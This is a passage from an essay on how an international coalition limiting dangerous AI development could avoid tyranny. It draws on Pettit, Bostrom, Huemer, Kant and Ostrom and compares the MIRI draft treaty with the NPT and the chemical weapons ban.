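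A veto protects a government from the coalition, but it does not protect citizens from that government and may even shield a government that oppresses them. But citizens also lose control of their own state if outsiders dominate it, which *The Domination of States* (2016) identifies as the starting point of Pettit's international theory.

### Why safety might require intrusive power

The best-known argument for giving governments much more power over dangerous technology comes from Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His reasoning runs as follows:

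1. If technological development continues, it may eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
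3. Deterrence, secrecy and restrictions on materials help only in some cases. Secrets leak or others rediscover them, the materials may be everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.
4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both.
5. Governments would need years to build these capacities, but might have only days between learning of the danger and facing an attack. They may have to build them in advance.

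Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes only that it gives governments one reason to build the system, which they would have to weigh against the dangers.

He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device around the neck that continuously sends out video and sound. AI software flags suspicious behaviour for an officer, who reviews the recording and can send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

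The errors would also harm many innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, or more than 8,000 in a population of 8 billion. He also imagines a public so frightened by the loss of several cities that it supports locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, catching 8,000 plotters would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

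Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reaches a similar place from the opposite political direction. He is sympathetic to libertarianism and presents the argument as one he finds hard to answer:

1. Human extinction would be enormously costly. If the species could last another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion people would live in that time, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs 100 million lives on average.
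2. Technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and nearly all of it can do harm as well as good.
3. Eventually a single person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
4. People are so diverse that somebody will want to.
5. Governments cannot restrict or defend against every such technology, because they cannot foresee them all and because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
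6. Everyone may therefore have to live under close monitoring, including (he adds "especially") government officials.

Huemer leaves a blank for a better alternative and asks his readers to fill it in.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is strong. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of trying to destroy the world in a given year, the chance that nobody tried would be about 0.03%. The third premise is weaker, because technology can keep getting more powerful without ever putting extinction within one person's reach. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that, as far as anyone knows, no other group has ever had one. He treats this as luck, since physics might have made the bomb easy to build. That is fair, but it supports the premise only as a possibility, not as the continuation of a trend.

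### A few builders or billions

Bostrom's case for watching everybody depends on who can use the technology. If anyone can cause a catastrophe with household materials, governments have to monitor individuals. If only a few powerful states can, the problem is their incentives, and Bostrom thinks it is less clear that monitoring citizens would help. It might make conflict worse by strengthening governments already preparing for war. These states need an agreement they can verify and enforce. Bostrom mentions AI as one possible source of such a danger.

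Frontier AI currently has few builders because training requires thousands of chips, so a coalition can monitor data centres and leave nearly everyone else alone. If better methods eventually made home computers powerful enough for this training, the coalition would have to search homes or give up the limit. The MIRI draft's research restrictions would burden a limited number of specialists now so that governments would not have to monitor billions of people later. Those specialists would lose real freedoms, though, and the restrictions would not prevent the later monitoring if somebody made the same discoveries anyway.

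### Would the cure be worse?

Huemer's readers pointed out that governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. He agreed, but replied that this doesn't show how to stop a lone attacker. Bostrom also acknowledges that global governance would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never permit the experiments that could reveal something better.

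The risk of tyranny grows the longer a surveillance system lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system would prevent a one-off 10% chance of catastrophe but has a 0.5% chance each year of coming under the control of a permanent dictatorship. The chance of dictatorship is about 5% over ten years and about 22% over fifty. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the system is worth having only if it lasts less than about twenty years. Surveillance is therefore much easier to defend if a government can dismantle it.

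Bostrom suggests splitting control of the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and giving each official only the information they need. He also points out that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one from being built in a panic. He concedes that more study is needed to determine whether such safeguards would work in practice.

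A government that has the power to reduce danger could also fail to use it for that purpose. Many states subsidise fuel use that harms their own people, although they could stop. A world authority would face lobbies and rivalries too, and would have its own reasons to want powerful weapons. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, and Huemer credits the Soviet bloc's surveillance with suppressing crime. But watching citizens gave no protection against their government, which ran the vast secret biological weapons programme described earlier.

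Narrower defences avoid some of these dangers. Governments could guard against engineered diseases by improving vaccines, masks and air filters, screening staff in certain laboratories, and having a few monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures like these, but adds that they cover only some threats and may not last. Huemer doubts that defenders can keep up. He cites the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets that if they built missile defences, the United States would respond by building more missiles, which were cheaper. Defences also have to be in place everywhere before an attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

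These objections show that narrower defences cannot protect against every possible invention. A binding coalition doesn't have to, because it limits a named technology and needs only enough power to enforce that limit. Bostrom's case for a general capacity does not automatically justify giving the coalition more power.

People can also lose freedom when they refuse to form any coalition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming spread because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers. Early farmers were less healthy, and most people would probably not have chosen the change, but competition left them little choice. Pettit's definition doesn't cover this loss of freedom, because it counts only domination by a person or an organisation, not pressure from competition.

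Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from settling the future in this way: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defences good enough to let each community ignore its rivals. If, for illustration, there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and a 70% chance of inadequate defences given neither of the first two, the chance that all three will be missing is about 34%. Raising the chance of coordination from 40% to 70% would halve that figure without making a world government more likely.

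### Does consent make the difference?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this story the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The ropes stop Ulysses from doing what he wants while he hears the song, but the crew does not dominate him, because it is following his own orders.

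A government might likewise fear that a future leader, alarmed by rumours of a rival's progress, will be tempted to race. By joining a coalition, it can bind that leader in advance. Pettit similarly distinguishes constraints that a state does not endorse, which compromise its freedom, from those it opts into by treaty.

Comparing treaties to Ulysses makes them look better than they are. Ulysses tied up only himself, he knew what the temptation would be, and the ropes came off once the ship had passed the island. Elster later had doubts about extending the story to politics, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later majorities. Arms treaties differ too, because members accept limits mainly in exchange for limits on their rivals. Consent still matters in such an exchange, but so do fair terms and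 the freedom of each side to refuse.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic argument for unanimous consent in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A person choosing a voting rule has to consider both the harm from decisions that others make against her wishes and the time and effort of bargaining. The harm falls as the required majority rises and disappears when everyone must agree, but bargaining takes more time and effort as more people have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

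Suppose a coalition has ten members and a decision needs *n* votes. If each member's expected harm from unwanted decisions is 6(10 − *n*) and its bargaining burden is *n*²/2, the total is lowest, at 42, when *n* is 6. If unwanted decisions do twice as much harm, the total is lowest, at 50, when *n* is 10. A coalition should therefore require unanimity before it takes away something vital, and use smaller majorities for routine matters such as approving an inspection.

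Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China can each block changes to the rules. Any other state that joined would be consenting to the existing rules and to whatever those two governments later replaced them with.

A unanimity rule also has a serious weakness. It protects the status quo, so if the alternative to agreement is a dangerous race, one government can impose that race on everyone by refusing to sign. It can also demand large concessions in exchange for its consent.

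### Kant's halfway house

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant thought that reason pointed towards a world republic whose laws would bind states as laws bind citizens. But he believed states would not accept one, so he proposed a federation of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members. He also feared that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, and it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

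Kant's federation would be safe from tyranny largely because it would be weak. It would have no common laws backed by force, and in a later work he described a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time. If a technology is so dangerous that a single defection could be fatal, a binding coalition has to be stronger than this, with inspectors and penalties. But it can stay far short of a world state if its members give up only the freedom to build that technology.

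In *Choose coordination not chaos*, Wood (2025) notes that some people reject AI coordination because they fear it will slide into global dictatorship, while others think it cannot work without one. He answers that countries can start with small agreements and expand them without any meaningful loss of sovereignty. That is plausible if each expansion requires fresh consent, but starting small offers little protection against dictatorship if officials can extend the coalition's powers by themselves.

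### When consent is not enough

Consent given under pressure can mean very little. Pettit counts economic sanctions, and threats to exclude a state from important international bodies, as interference. A coalition that cuts off a poor country's chips until it joins cannot treat that country's signature as proof that it agreed. But Pettit's theory entitles states only to "sovereign liberties" that all can enjoy at once, and these do not include inflicting harms such as dangerous climate change on everyone else. On this view, penalising a project that endangers other countries need not be domination, provided that common rules define the offence and apply to the enforcers too. Refusing a country medicines until it signs would be much harder to defend.

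Later generations never agreed to the coalition's rules. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years, when a new majority of adults would have replaced the old one. About half the people now alive were born after the NPT became permanent in 1995. They can accept that decision partly because their governments can still withdraw or negotiate changes. Future enforcement could be harder to undo. Assadi suggests that AI systems might let one generation's choices last indefinitely, because the systems do not age and their owners can reset them whenever their goals drift. If an AI system enforced a treaty and no human could switch it off, later generations would be bound by the decisions of people long dead.

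Jefferson's argument also applies to building dangerous technology, because a generation that builds something irreversible binds its descendants more tightly than any treaty could. This supports setting limits now and reviewing them regularly.

Citizens often have not agreed to the treaties their governments sign. A dictator can sign one without asking anyone, and even an elected government may negotiate in secret. Under Pettit's theory, a treaty is the people's own act only if they control the state that signed it. By that standard, an agreement between the United States and China would lack the consent of Chinese citizens, who cannot vote out their government. But a coalition that admitted only democracies would exclude China, whose membership is essential. A coalition would do better to limit the powers it gives to every member government. An agreement to monitor large data centres gives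 a dictator little power he doesn't already have, but one that requires members to monitor researchers' private messages gives him an international excuse to do so.

### Communities that police themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who limit one another without an outside ruler. Many economists had assumed that herders sharing a pasture would overgraze it unless a government took control of it or divided it into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries under rules they made themselves.

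In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, a rule of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The cows were easy to count as they went up the mountain. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half of the fine, which gave him a reason to check. The villagers who used the pasture also voted on its rules.

Ostrom found that the long-lasting arrangements shared eight features, which she called design principles:

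1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
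8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, smaller organisations sit within larger ones.

These findings describe communities that lasted, and applying them does not guarantee success. Experiments offer some support for the finding about consent. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of students earn money from a shared resource. Groups that could talk and chose their own penalties came close to the highest possible joint earnings. When the experimenters imposed a system of penalties on groups that could not talk, the students spent so much on punishing one another that they gained little.

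Like Törbel's villagers, states must do their own enforcing, and few enough have advanced AI that each can know the others. The principle about monitors also transfers well, since OPCW and IAEA inspectors already report to governing bodies that member states elect.

The differences are larger. Villagers could watch one another every day, and their children would be neighbours too. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom and four colleagues (1999) wrote that moving to a global scale is difficult because of cultural differences, faster change, the need for every state to agree, and having only one planet to experiment on. Törbel's penalties could also start small because the village could survive a few extra cows. A coalition can use mild penalties for a late declaration or an unregistered cluster of chips, but it might not survive a first serious breach. Ostrom's principles are therefore more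 useful for keeping a coalition fair than for making it strong enough.

### Seven safeguards

The arguments about domination and consent, together with Ostrom's findings, suggest a short list of conditions:

- **Narrow scope:** the coalition may limit only the technology that the treaty names.
- **Equal rules:** strong members face the same limits and inspections as weak ones.
- **Independent judgement:** the accuser does not decide whether a breach has happened.
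- **Appeal:** the accused can have another body review the decision, and so can a citizen whose work the rules forbid.
- **Least intrusive inspection:** inspectors learn only what they need in order to check compliance.
- **Exit:** a member can leave without suffering more than the loss of the coalition's benefits.
- **Expiry:** the powers lapse unless members renew them.

Exit and appeal matter most in combination. A member can still leave if it has no way to challenge a decision, but it needs a fair hearing when leaving is not an option. The table applies the list to two treaties in force and to two of the proposals described earlier.

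| | Chemical weapons ban | NPT | MIRI draft | International AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | Good. Peaceful chemistry stays legal | Good. Peaceful nuclear power stays legal | Mixed. Covers research and teaching as well as large training runs | Mixed. One technology, but the body itself holds it |
| **Equal rules** | Good. The same ban for all | Poor. Five members may keep their weapons | Mixed. The same training limits, but two members control amendments | Mixed. All states give up frontier projects, but the body's managers gain great power |
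| **Independent judgement** | Mixed. Inspectors establish facts, members vote on penalties | Mixed. The IAEA's board finds breaches, but five states can veto UN action | Poor. Two members can each block a finding | Poor unless a separate body judges |
| **Appeal** | Weak. Going to court needs both sides' consent | Weak. Arbitration excludes the board's findings of breach | Weak. The council judges breaches and reviews members' responses | Would need a court outside the monopoly |
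| **Least intrusive inspection** | Good. Hosts may shield unrelated secrets | Fairly good. Focused on nuclear material | Poor. Access to code and data for larger runs | Fairly good. Mainly tracks essential chips |
| **Exit** | Good. 90 days' notice | Good. Three months' notice | Poor. Twelve months, and the member gives up key hardware | Poor. A departing member has no frontier project to return to |
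| **Expiry** | None, but regular reviews | None since 1995, but regular reviews | A review every three years, with a halt that may last decades | Hard to end, since somebody must inherit the technology |

The chemical weapons ban does best at avoiding tyranny, but most of its members had little use for chemical weapons, so treating one another fairly required little sacrifice. An AI monopoly would need less inspection than the MIRI draft, but it would concentrate the technology in one place. If its managers escaped control, states might have no means of resisting them. The MIRI draft spreads that risk by stopping everyone from building more capable systems, but it is more intrusive.

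### When fairness gets in the way

Several safeguards against tyranny make a coalition easier to cheat. A narrow scope lets members move their competition to areas the rules don't cover, gentle inspection may miss a hidden site, and expiry dates and easy exit can help a member that is preparing to race. Strictly equal rules can also keep out the states that matter most. The five nuclear powers would probably not have joined a treaty that required them to disarm by a fixed date.

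Requiring independent panels to agree reduces false accusations but lets more cheats escape. Suppose two panels each recognise 90% of real breaches and wrongly condemn 10% of innocent members, and that their errors are unrelated. If both must agree before the coalition acts, only 1% of innocent members face punishment, but 19% of cheats escape. If either panel is enough, 1% of cheats escape, but 19% of innocent members face punishment. The right choice depends on how severe the coalition's response would be. One panel might be enough to justify a closer inspection, while an attack on a country's data centre should require more than two to agree.

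Hearings and appeals can also take too long to stop a forbidden project. If the project takes ten months and members discover it after four, a three-month hearing followed by a four-month appeal would end a month after the project was finished. The coalition could instead order the suspicious work to stop as soon as it had reasonable evidence, and decide on penalties later. If the member turned out to be innocent, the others could compensate it for the months of work it lost.

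The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with part of this problem. A short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within twelve hours to stop it. The accused cannot use delay or a few friendly votes to hide a breach, but a large majority can block an inspection meant to harass. The MIRI draft instead requires approval before an inspection can go ahead, so the veto that protects the United States and China from harassment could also hide a breach.

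Some safeguards against tyranny barely weaken enforcement, or even help it. A member is more likely to accept inspectors if they cannot carry off its secrets, as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory showed, and more likely to support a penalty if it trusts the body that found the breach. Opening the strongest members to the same inspections as everyone else would also improve enforcement, since their breaches would do the most damage. The hardest conflict is over exit, because a member needs to be able to escape a coalition that has become oppressive, but the others need to stop it from leaving to build the technology they fear. A coalition can partly reconcile these needs by letting a member leave its council, budget and other rules on ordinary notice, while keeping inspectors at the member's largest data centres long enough for the others to respond.
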